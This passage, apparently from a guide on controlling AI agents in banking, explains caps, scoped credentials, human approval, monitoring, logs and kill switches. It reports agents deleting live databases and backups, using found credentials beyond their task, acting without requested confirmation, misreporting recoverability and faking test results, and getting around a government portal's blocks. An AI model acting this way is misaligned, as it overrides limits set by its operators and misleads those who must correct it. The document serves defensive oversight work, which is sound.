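On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American broker, turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the resulting loss to a routine software update.

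Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch turned Power Peg on again. Power Peg had originally counted completed trades and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

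By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had controls, but none of them stopped the router. A price limit rejected orders too far from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including these. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to any software that could block an order. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

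Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Later, while trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This turned on Power Peg there too and made the problem worse.

### Checks before each order

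The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to stop an order from reaching the market if its price or size is outside set limits, it appears to duplicate another order, or it would take a customer or the whole firm over a credit or capital limit. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

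The rule's checks work without anyone judging whether the software trades well, so they are a useful model for agents. A checkpoint like the one proposed in SAFR could check each of the dispute agent's refunds just before payment. The position matters, as it did at Knight, which had checks in earlier parts of its system but too few at the router, the last point before the market.

Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For the dispute agent, the program would only need to check that the refunds on a dispute never add up to more than the disputed charge. It would then stop a second $80 refund on an $80 complaint, even though each payment is far below $500.

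Letters are harder to check than orders because they have no price or size for a program to test. A program can reject an order for 10 million shares because the number is too large, but a letter that gives a customer the wrong deadline for an appeal may have the same length, format and recipient as a correct one. Mistakes in letters are also harder to undo. A broker can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, though perhaps at a loss, but a bank cannot take back what a customer has already read.

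Knight's experience also shows how a review of limits can fall short. When the rule took effect, its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It changed the system involved but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. Someone approving an agent should first identify the worst it could do with its credentials, then ask which piece of software would stop it.

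### Narrow permissions and separate backups

Two accidents with coding agents show how much the harm depends on permissions and backups. In the first, in July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, was in place at the time. The freeze did not stop the agent because it still had write access to the database.

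The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results. A bank should therefore test its backups to find out what it can recover, rather than rely on the agent's answer. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive announced plans to separate development databases from live ones and improve data restoration. Both fixes reduce the harm from a bad decision without requiring the agent to make better ones.

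Another agent did more damage at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April 2026.

The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. According to a post on bubbles.town, it searched for others and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the cloud provider asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the data. The outage after the deletion lasted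 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. According to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The article also warns that parts of the story come from the agent's own explanation.

If the token had worked only for web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. PocketOS could have restored the backups if they had been on separate storage. The agent's search for other credentials was not an isolated case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar one, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching files for other access tokens.

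The bank could give the dispute agent a new credential for each case, one that opens only the accounts involved and expires when the case closes. If the agent confused two customers with the same surname, it could not change the wrong customer's record. This takes more engineering than one permanent credential, and the agent could no longer look for patterns of fraud across many accounts. A separate system could search for these patterns and send the agent only the result.

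The bank should also withhold permissions for actions it never allows, such as closing an account, because the agent may not follow a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. But the permission to block cards covers every card, so the checkpoint also has to compare card numbers.

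*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying prohibitions first, then approving low-risk actions automatically, and sending the rest to a person. This way, a general rule that allows card blocks cannot override a ban on blocking certain cards. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report also includes prohibited actions among its controls, according to a response by Certavixx Technologies.

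After a refusal, an agent may try another way to do the task, which is useful if that way is harmless. Anthropic's coding tool therefore lets the agent try again but turns to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. A bank could apply a similar limit to each dispute. Such limits should not depend on what the agent has read, because anyone who manipulates its inputs may be able to redirect the agent.

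### Caps on each refund and on the daily total

The dispute agent handles about 333 cases a day. If it wrongly refunded the full $500 in every one, the bank would lose

333 × $500 = $166,500

in a day. A daily cap of $20,000 on all its refunds would limit the loss to $20,000. The bank doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes for this limit to hold, which is a great advantage when tests say so little about rare events.

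Setting a cap that does not interrupt normal work is difficult. If the agent approves 70% of claims and the average refund is $80, it pays out about $18,650 on a typical day. If individual refunds have a standard deviation of $80, the total would exceed $20,000 about one day in six. A cap of $25,000 instead of $20,000 would almost never interrupt a normal day and would add only $5,000 to the largest possible daily loss. Real totals vary more than in this calculation, because a data breach at one large shop could cause hundreds of valid claims at once. When the agent reaches the cap, staff should handle the remaining cases, because customers are still entitled to an answer on time.

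A cap can be much weaker than it looks, depending on how the total is counted. Some of Knight's limits ignored orders it had sent that had not yet led to trades. A bank that counts only completed refunds would make the same mistake, because the agent could approve thousands of dollars more while earlier payments were still going through. If ten copies of the agent run at once and each keeps its own count, a $20,000 cap becomes $200,000.

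A daily cap also resets each morning, so an agent that paid out $20,000 in wrong refunds every day would cost the bank $600,000 in a month. Reaching the cap two days in a row should therefore suspend refunds until someone finds the reason. A small fraud might never reach the cap. Someone who stole $1,000 a day would take $30,000 a month, and the daily total would still look normal.

Narrower caps help with such cases. Suppose a fraudster submits the same successful $500 complaint 50 times against one small shop. The daily cap would stop the agent after at most 40 refunds, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff to handle theirs. A cap of $1,500 a day per shop would stop the fraud after three refunds without delaying claims against other shops, though large retailers would need a higher cap.

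### Harms that a money cap does not cover

Card blocks do not count towards a refund cap, because no money leaves the bank. In the running example, a wrongly blocked account costs $5,000 on average. An agent that wrongly blocked an account in every case would cause $1.67 million of harm in a day, ten times the worst loss from refunds.

The bank can instead cap the number of cards the agent blocks each day. If 5% of disputes justify a block, the agent blocks about 17 cards on a normal day. A cap of 25 would leave room for ordinary variation and limit the harm to $125,000 a day. The bank would have to let staff raise the cap quickly during a real wave of fraud, when refusing to block cards would harm customers.

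Limiting the number of letters is less useful, because one false letter can do serious harm and the agent has to send hundreds a day. The bank can instead limit what the letters contain. The agent could choose from a set of approved letters, and a separate program could fill in the name, address, amount and deadline from the bank's records. The agent could still choose the wrong letter, but it could no longer invent a fee or copy details from another customer's receipt, as it did in the illustrative test. An employee would write the letters for unusual cases.

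Some harms arise from a combination of steps that are each allowed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the final request shows what the file contains.

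One monitor records where each file's contents came from and compares this history with the user's original instructions. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked the actions it flagged, the share of runs in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It blocked actions with an incomplete history too, which is a sensible choice for a bank. For the dispute agent, such a monitor could hold back any letter that contained material from another customer's file. The tests covered e-mail, documents and purchasing, so a bank would have to measure the detection rate on its own systems.

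### Delays and reversal

Delaying an action gives the bank time to cancel it. If the bank holds the dispute agent's letters until the next morning, staff who discover a fault in the afternoon can still withdraw that day's letters. But a delay helps only if a person or program looks for mistakes during it. If these checks catch half of the letters that reveal another customer's purchases, the bank can prevent half of those disclosures.

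The right delay depends on how much harm waiting could do. Holding a letter for a day is usually harmless, but waiting a day to block a stolen card gives the thief another day to spend. For card blocks, the bank could let the agent act immediately but make each block expire after 24 hours unless an employee approves a longer one. If the agent blocked a card by mistake, the card would then work again within a day, even if the customer never complained.

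Refunds are easier to undo if they begin as provisional credits, which the bank can withdraw if the shop proves that the customer made the purchase. But by then, a fraudster may already have spent the money and closed the account.

Before an agent changes a record, the bank should save the old entry and store the copy where the agent's credentials give it no access. The bank should also practise restoring these copies, which is an easy way to find errors in the recovery instructions. Knight's staff made the firm's loss worse by undoing the wrong change under pressure.

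*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes restoring a system from repairing its effects on the outside world. After unblocking a card, the bank may still have to find out which payments failed, contact the customer's landlord or pay her late fee. The recovery plan for each action should therefore cover the effects on the customer as well as the database.

### What human approval costs

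Human approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules miss, such as a small refund to a customer who did make the purchase. Morrison Foerster reports that under the OCC's framework, the number of cases is one factor that may determine how closely people are involved.

Approving everything would be expensive, so a bank might require approval only for the 5% of cases with a card block and another 10% with a large refund. At four minutes each, the work would take

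10,000 × 15% × 4 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a month.

At $40 an hour, this would cost $4,000. It would also make some customers wait, especially at night if the reviewers work only during the day.

The share of an agent's cases that need human review can be hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a bank with 10,000 disputes a month and four minutes per review, the difference would be 64 hours a month. One possible reason is that systems differ in how well their confidence scores identify wrong answers.

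### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The 100 hours are useful only if reviewers notice when the agent is wrong. Steptoe warns that merely naming a reviewer may not provide meaningful oversight, and research on automation bias supports this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two common errors, following a machine's bad advice and overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. A bank should therefore make rejecting a proposal as easy as approving it. If reviewers can approve a card block with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably approve some blocks they should have rejected.

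Experienced staff may do better than such experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing something close to their real work. Employees who settle disputes resemble these experts, although 13 studies is a small sample.

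Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests; an earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do seem to read some proposals closely.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, caught 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

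These results favour a feature that Anthropic was promoting. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer or a bank employee would. The automated check was also weaker on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier article, the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and the company wrote that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

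Still, the fall from 17% to 5% should worry a bank. Fifteen per cent of the dispute agent's cases is 50 approvals a day. The table applies catch rates from coding and office tasks to the ten accounts the agent would wrongly block in a month, assuming that catching a mistake avoids the whole $5,000. The 45% is the share of unsafe requests that participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught with an ordinary approval prompt.

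| Share of wrong blocks caught | Source of the rate | Harm avoided a month | After $4,000 of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | $2,500 | −$1,500 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $6,800 | $2,800 |
| 45% | Ordinary prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues | $22,500 | $18,500 |

The same 100 hours of review can thus lose money or save several times their cost. A bank can't learn its own reviewers' catch rate from published figures, but it can estimate it through drills with planted mistakes, provided that the system never carries them out. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate would probably be between about 51% and 91%, and even 51% would be enough to justify the cost.

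### Do fewer, better-informed approvals work better?

A common explanation for these figures is that reviewers fail because they see too many requests with too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, offers some support for this. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

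The claim that sending reviewers fewer requests helps has more theory than evidence behind it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, rather than observing real ones. In the simulation, an agent is safest when it refers some but not all of its actions to a person, because extra requests reduce the attention left for the dangerous ones.

Yan tested the idea on 113 people in a preregistered study, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Each person supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others first wrote general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests for a decision from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the seven.

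The rules were not the main cause. Participants had set 81% of them to make the assistant ask each time. When it asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules. In a third group, a model screened the 18 actions and sent ten to a person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, so fewer requests did not visibly help either.

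The study is evidence against assuming that reviewers with fewer decisions will make better ones, but it does not settle the question for a bank. Its participants spent little more than two minutes on their decisions, too short a time for much fatigue to develop, and the groups differed in more than the number of requests.

There is stronger evidence for giving human approvers better information. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make a total of 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the prompt presented the same facts as a short statement of the action's overall effect, linked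 to the evidence.

Most of the improvement thus came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising them better is uncertain, since the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points but ranged from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also tested a clearer display. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A bank should therefore not treat reviewers' confidence as evidence that a new screen works.

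Better-informed reviewers also rejected more legitimate requests. Reviewers approved 91.7% of these requests with the ordinary prompt and 85.8% with the best one. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, but the dispute agent might propose only ten wrong blocks among the 1,500 cases it sends for approval each month. At the study's rates, reviewers using the best prompt would catch about three more wrong blocks a month and reject about 87 more legitimate actions. If each wrong block costs $5,000 and each needless rejection costs $20 in staff time, the better prompt would still save about $13,700 a month. However, reviewers who see a mistake only once in 150 cases may pay less attention than the volunteers did, which would reduce the benefit.

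For a card block, a good approval screen would show the complaint, the number of the disputed card, the number of the card the agent proposes to block, and any payments due from that card. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user could recover from the action. The bank could also have reviewers decide before they see the agent's proposal. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. It takes longer, so it suits a sample of cases or the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

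### Choosing limits for the dispute agent

Reviewers miss an uncertain share of mistakes, so the bank should not rely on their approval alone where a mistake would be irreversible. It can use software for checks that have exact rules and leave questions of judgement to reviewers. The table gives one possible set of limits for the dispute agent, which needs strict ones because it is a Tier 1 agent. The figures are again illustrative.

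| Action | Limits in software | Delay | Human approval | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | No more than the disputed charge or $500; $20,000 a day in total | Credit is provisional at first | Large refunds | Withdraw the credit |
| Card block | Only the card named in the complaint; 25 a day | None | To extend a block beyond 24 hours | Unblock the card and repair missed payments |
| Note in the customer record | Add only, never overwrite | None | None | Delete the note |
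| Letter | Approved texts, with details from the bank's records | Until the next morning | Any other text, which an employee writes | None once the letter has gone |

Before release, validators should test the limits separately from the agent. If the agent never tries to refund $600, its test runs don't show whether the software would block that refund. A short script can use the agent's credentials in the copied systems to request a refund of $501, a second refund on the same dispute, a block on another customer's card and a refund that takes the day's total over the cap. It should also send several requests at the same moment, in case each one passes before the program has counted the others. These tests take far fewer runs than tests of the agent's judgement, because a fixed rule produces the same result for the same request under the same conditions. The bank should repeat them whenever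 it changes the payment system, the credentials or the limits.

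## Monitoring, changing and stopping an agent in use

The limits on the dispute agent cap the harm a fault can cause, but someone still has to notice the fault, stop the agent and put things right for customers. The amount of harm depends largely on how long that takes.

The bank can check a scorecard's figures every month or quarter because borrowers take months to default. If the bank finds a problem, it can raise the cut-off for the next applicants. Between two quarterly reviews, the dispute agent would handle 30,000 cases and take about 240,000 steps. For a Tier 1 agent, the bank should check some signals within minutes.

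### Signals to watch

| Signal | When the bank sees it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused actions | Within seconds | Attempts to go beyond the agent's limits | Harmful actions that the limits allow |
| Refunds and card blocks against their caps | Within minutes | A loop or a sudden wave of fraud | Small, steady losses |
| Unlisted changes | The same night | Changes to the wrong card or record | Wrong decisions about the right card |
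| Reversals by staff | Within days | Refunds and blocks that employees found to be wrong | Mistakes that nobody reviewed |
| Complaints | After days or weeks | Harm that customers noticed | Refunds to people who were not owed them |

Unlisted changes are harder to find in live systems than in a test, because employees and other programs change the same records all day. The bank can solve this by giving the agent its own account on each system. Every night, a program lists the changes made from that account and compares them with the complaints. If the agent blocked a card that isn't in any complaint, the program sends the case to an employee.

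A single refused refund of $501 shows that the limit works. A jump from two refusals a day to 40 suggests that someone has changed the instructions or is trying to manipulate the agent. A drop to zero may mean that the program that checks the limits has failed. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero recommend watching for repeated attempts close to a limit, before the agent breaks one. They work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank, but the views are their own.

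They also propose comparing the actions that agents take with the mix of actions the bank expects, using

*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / ln 2,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. *M*₂ is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose the dispute agent normally gives a refund without blocking the card in 65% of cases, gives a refund and blocks the card in 5%, rejects 25% and passes 5% to staff. If refunds with a block rise to 10% and refunds without one fall to 60%, *M*₂ is 0.993. This is a meaningful fall, although the value is still close to perfect agreement, because chance variation on a normal day of 333 cases would leave *M*₂ at about 0.998 on average. The bank should base its alarm threshold on how *M*₂ varies on its own normal days, because a round number such as 0.95 would miss the change.

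De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tried the measure in a simulation in which behaviour first shifted among harmless actions and only later towards a prohibited one. The measure gave a median warning of 65 time steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers chose that order of events, so the result shows only that early warning is possible. The measure would also miss an agent that blocked the usual number of cards but picked the wrong ones.

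Monitoring is of little use if it raises too many false alarms. Narayanan and Nagaraj monitor changes in an agent's written reasoning. Among the most critical agents, a simple way of setting the alarm threshold flagged roughly 90% of those behaving normally. A better-matched method removed these false alarms in their simulation. They also take no irreversible step on the basis of a single alarm.

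### Why averages hide rare harms

In the running example, an agent with 98% accuracy makes 200 errors a month, ten of which are wrongly blocked accounts. If wrong blocks double to 20 and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 97.9%. Chance alone typically moves monthly accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. The ten extra wrong blocks would cost another $50,000 a month.

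Counting wrong blocks separately works better but is still slow. If the bank investigates whenever it finds 17 or more in a month, it will have a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate of wrong blocks doubles, the bank will have a 78% chance of catching the change in the first month. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. The bank should investigate every such event, because one wrongly blocked account may be enough to identify the cause.

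The bank first has to find the mistakes. If staff recheck 500 randomly chosen cases a month, the sample will contain about 25 card blocks and, on average, one wrong block every two months. If they instead recheck all 500 cards the agent blocks in a month, they could catch all ten mistakes with about the same work. A smaller random sample is still useful for finding errors nobody thought to look for.

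### Records that allow staff to reconstruct an action

The bank has to record each step as the agent takes it. If a customer complains in May about a card that the agent blocked in March, staff can't find out what happened by running the case again, because the agent may take different steps.

For every action, the log should contain:

- the case, the time and the account the agent used
- the versions of the language model, instructions and tools
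- the complaint and evidence exactly as the agent received them
- each tool call, with the details the agent sent and the reply it got
- the result of each limit check, and the version of the rule
- who approved the action, what the screen showed them and how long they took
- the record before and after the change

The agent's explanation is worth keeping, but it may not match what led to the action. The bank should store the log where it cannot be changed with the agent's credentials. At 50 kilobytes a step, a month of 80,000 steps takes up about 4 gigabytes, so storage costs almost nothing. Protecting privacy is harder, because the log holds complaints, receipts and account details. Morrison Foerster lists logs among the data for which a bank may need to govern access and retention.

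The aim, according to National Law Review, is to keep records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions. A bank can test this by asking an employee who did not build the agent to explain each action in ten old cases using only the log. If they can't explain some of the actions, it is usually easy to identify what information the log is missing.

### The loss before a stop

Once an agent starts making a costly mistake repeatedly, the bank can estimate its loss as

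loss before a stop = actions per hour × loss per action × hours to detect and halt.

The dispute agent handles about 14 cases an hour. If a fault made it wrongly refund $500 in every case and staff took six hours to notice and stop it, the loss would be

14 × $500 × 6 = $42,000.

If a fault instead made the agent loop back through old disputes and refund 600 of them an hour, six hours would cost $1.8 million. The $20,000 daily cap would stop the loop after 40 refunds, or about four minutes, and the slower fault after just under three hours.

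The bank can also use a circuit breaker, which halts an agent automatically when a figure exceeds a set limit. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists circuit breakers and rate limits among the safeguards a bank should consider. A breaker set at 30 refunds in any hour would stop the loop after three minutes and $15,000 in refunds. The bank also needs the daily cap because the breaker would not stop a fault that ran at 14 refunds an hour.

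Suppose that, of the six hours, staff took five and a half to notice the slower fault, 20 minutes to reach someone with authority to stop the agent, and ten minutes to stop it. A switch that worked in one minute would save about $1,000, while noticing the fault in half the time would save about $19,000.

Harm often continues after the agent stops, but the formula leaves out this later harm. For example, a customer whose card stays blocked may keep missing payments until someone unblocks it.

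### A delay of 84 days

Detection can take much longer than six hours. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "found a way around" the portal's blocks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached anyone's personal Medicare information.

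Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that the agent also wrote to files in the system, and that OpenAI learned of the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI notified the government 30 days later, on 10 September.

The notice was a five-paragraph e-mail to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays press reports and OpenAI's account. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. They told the government's cyber security agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports government delays. OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but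 that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

OpenAI did not learn of the access until 54 of the 84 days had passed. It found the problem in a review of earlier training and evaluation work, prompted by a different incident, the July attack on Hugging Face. In 54 days, a dispute agent that wrongly blocked ten accounts a month would block 18, at a cost of $90,000. Even a perfect kill switch would not have helped during that time, because nobody would have known to use it.

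In the 30 days after discovery, a bank that has stopped its agent may still have customers who don't know that a letter revealed their purchases to a stranger. The bank should tell them what it knows without waiting for the investigation to finish. Morrison Foerster notes that laws and contracts may require notices, so the bank should list these duties and the people to contact before an incident occurs. It also needs an address where vendors can send urgent messages, and someone to read them at night and at weekends.

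### Which changes need which tests

Many faults begin with a change, so the approval should specify what the bank will retest after each type of change. The table gives one possible scheme for the dispute agent.

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | Any decision in any kind of case | All scenarios, several times each |
| New or reworded instruction | The intended cases, and sometimes others | Several runs of the affected scenarios and one run of all the rest |
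| New tool | The agent's possible actions and the accounts it can reach | All scenarios, new ones for the tool, the tests of the limits and the risk tier |
| Wider permission, such as $5,000 refunds | The size of a loss, and disputes the agent has never handled | Scenarios for the larger disputes, the tests of the limits and the risk tier |
| Corrected telephone number in a letter | That letter | A check of the letter |

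Mayer Brown advises putting any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control. Changes to the agent's instructions are the easiest to overlook, because anyone who can edit a text file can make one. The bank should let only a few people publish these changes, and the software should block any version that nobody has approved.

After a model update, validators should run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose each version runs every scenario five times and is scored on its most common result, and the old version gets 285 of 300 scenarios right while the new one gets 277. If the versions had been tested on different sets of scenarios, the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But suppose there are only 12 scenarios that one version gets right and the other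 gets wrong, and the old version is right on ten of them. If the versions were equally good, the old one would do at least that well on the 12 only about 2% of the time. The bank should find out why the new version failed those ten before it accepts the update.

The bank can then give the new version 5% of disputes while the old one handles the rest. This limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed. It adds little evidence about rare harm, since 500 cases without harm in a month are still consistent with a harm rate as high as 0.6%.

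#### When the supplier changes the model without notice

Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest that a program regularly check which version the supplier's system is running. With hourly checks, the dispute agent will handle at most about 14 cases on a new version before the bank finds out. In their design, an agent without a current validation cannot run. That is safe, but an update at midnight would leave the bank with no agent in the morning. Requiring human approval for every action until the tests are complete would be less disruptive, if enough reviewers are available.

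A supplier might also change something, such as a safety filter, without giving the model a new version number. To detect this, the bank can run 30 fixed scenarios every day, chosen because the agent has always handled each one the same way. If a change affects 10% of such cases, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will come out differently. If it affects only 1%, the chance is 26%, so a day with no differences does not prove that nothing has changed.

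National Law Review reports that the OCC's framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require vendors to give advance notice of material changes, and whether the bank may test, restrict or end its use of the system. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It could instead run a model with published weights on servers it controls. The version would then stay the same until the bank changed it, but the bank would have to maintain the system itself.

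When the bank discovers an unannounced change, it should use the log to find every case the agent has handled since the change took effect. Staff can first check the actions that are hardest to undo.

### What a kill switch must do

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners ask about kill switches in routine examinations. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Kill switches were named by 34%, and reporting AI failures to regulators by 38%. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two figures, but 72% is not the share of banks without a switch, because a bank could have one and still consider it a weak point.

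Telling an agent to stop is not a kill switch, because the agent may not obey. The switch has to work through the systems around it. For the dispute agent, it should:

1. refuse every further action at the checkpoint, from every copy of the agent
2. cancel the agent's credentials on the payment, card, customer and letter systems
3. hold letters and refunds that are waiting to go out
4. stop any task the agent has passed to another agent
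5. save the logs, instructions and open cases before anyone tries to repair the fault.

Closing an agent's account may not cut off its access immediately, because some systems issue access tokens that stay valid for a fixed time. If a token lasted an hour, the looping agent could pay out another $300,000 after someone pressed the switch, unless the checkpoint or a cap stopped it.

A complete stop is not always necessary. If only the letters are wrong, the bank can withdraw the agent's permission to send them and let refunds continue. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe responses that escalate from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation and finally shutdown. When staff don't know the cause, they should stop everything, because a fault in one action may affect others.

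Any trained employee on duty should be able to stop the agent if they suspect a fault. Without the agent, staff would settle 14 disputes an hour at 15 minutes each, which costs about $140 an hour in wages. A needless six-hour stop costs about $840, compared with $42,000 for the slower refund fault. On these figures, stopping is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50 is real. Restarting the agent should require the owner and a validator to agree that they have found the cause.

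#### Rehearsing a stop

National Law Review recommends including AI in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. These exercises can show whether people know whom to call but not whether the agent's credentials stop working, so the bank also has to stop the live agent from time to time.

In a drill, someone plants a harmless fault, such as a burst of refund requests to a test account, without warning the staff on duty. An observer records when the alarm sounds, when someone decides to stop the agent and when the agent takes its last action. Afterwards, a tester tries to issue a refund with each of the agent's old credentials. If only nine of the agent's ten copies have stopped, the bank has the same problem Knight Capital had with its eighth server.

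Some drills should be held at night, or when the usual decision-maker is away or the vendor is unavailable. The bank should also have staff handle disputes by hand for a full day. Handling 333 cases will take them about 83 hours of work, and the drill may reveal that they have forgotten how to do the job or no longer have access to the systems.

#### Unfinished cases

If disputes stay open for eight days on average while the bank waits for evidence, about 2,700 are open at any moment. Staff need a list of the steps the agent has completed in each case. An employee can start a case again if the agent has changed nothing, but otherwise must first find out what remains to be done. For example, a customer may have a refund but no letter, or a blocked card and no replacement.

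Legal deadlines keep running while the agent is off, so staff should sort the list by deadline and deal with possible wrong blocks first. They also have to review the 17 or so card blocks from the day of the stop before the 24-hour limit ends them, or thieves may be able to use the stolen cards again.

Other agents may depend on the one that stopped. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, the failure of one blocked the six that relied on it directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept working. A bank should know how many others rely on each of its agents before it has to stop one.

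### Harms visible only across several agents

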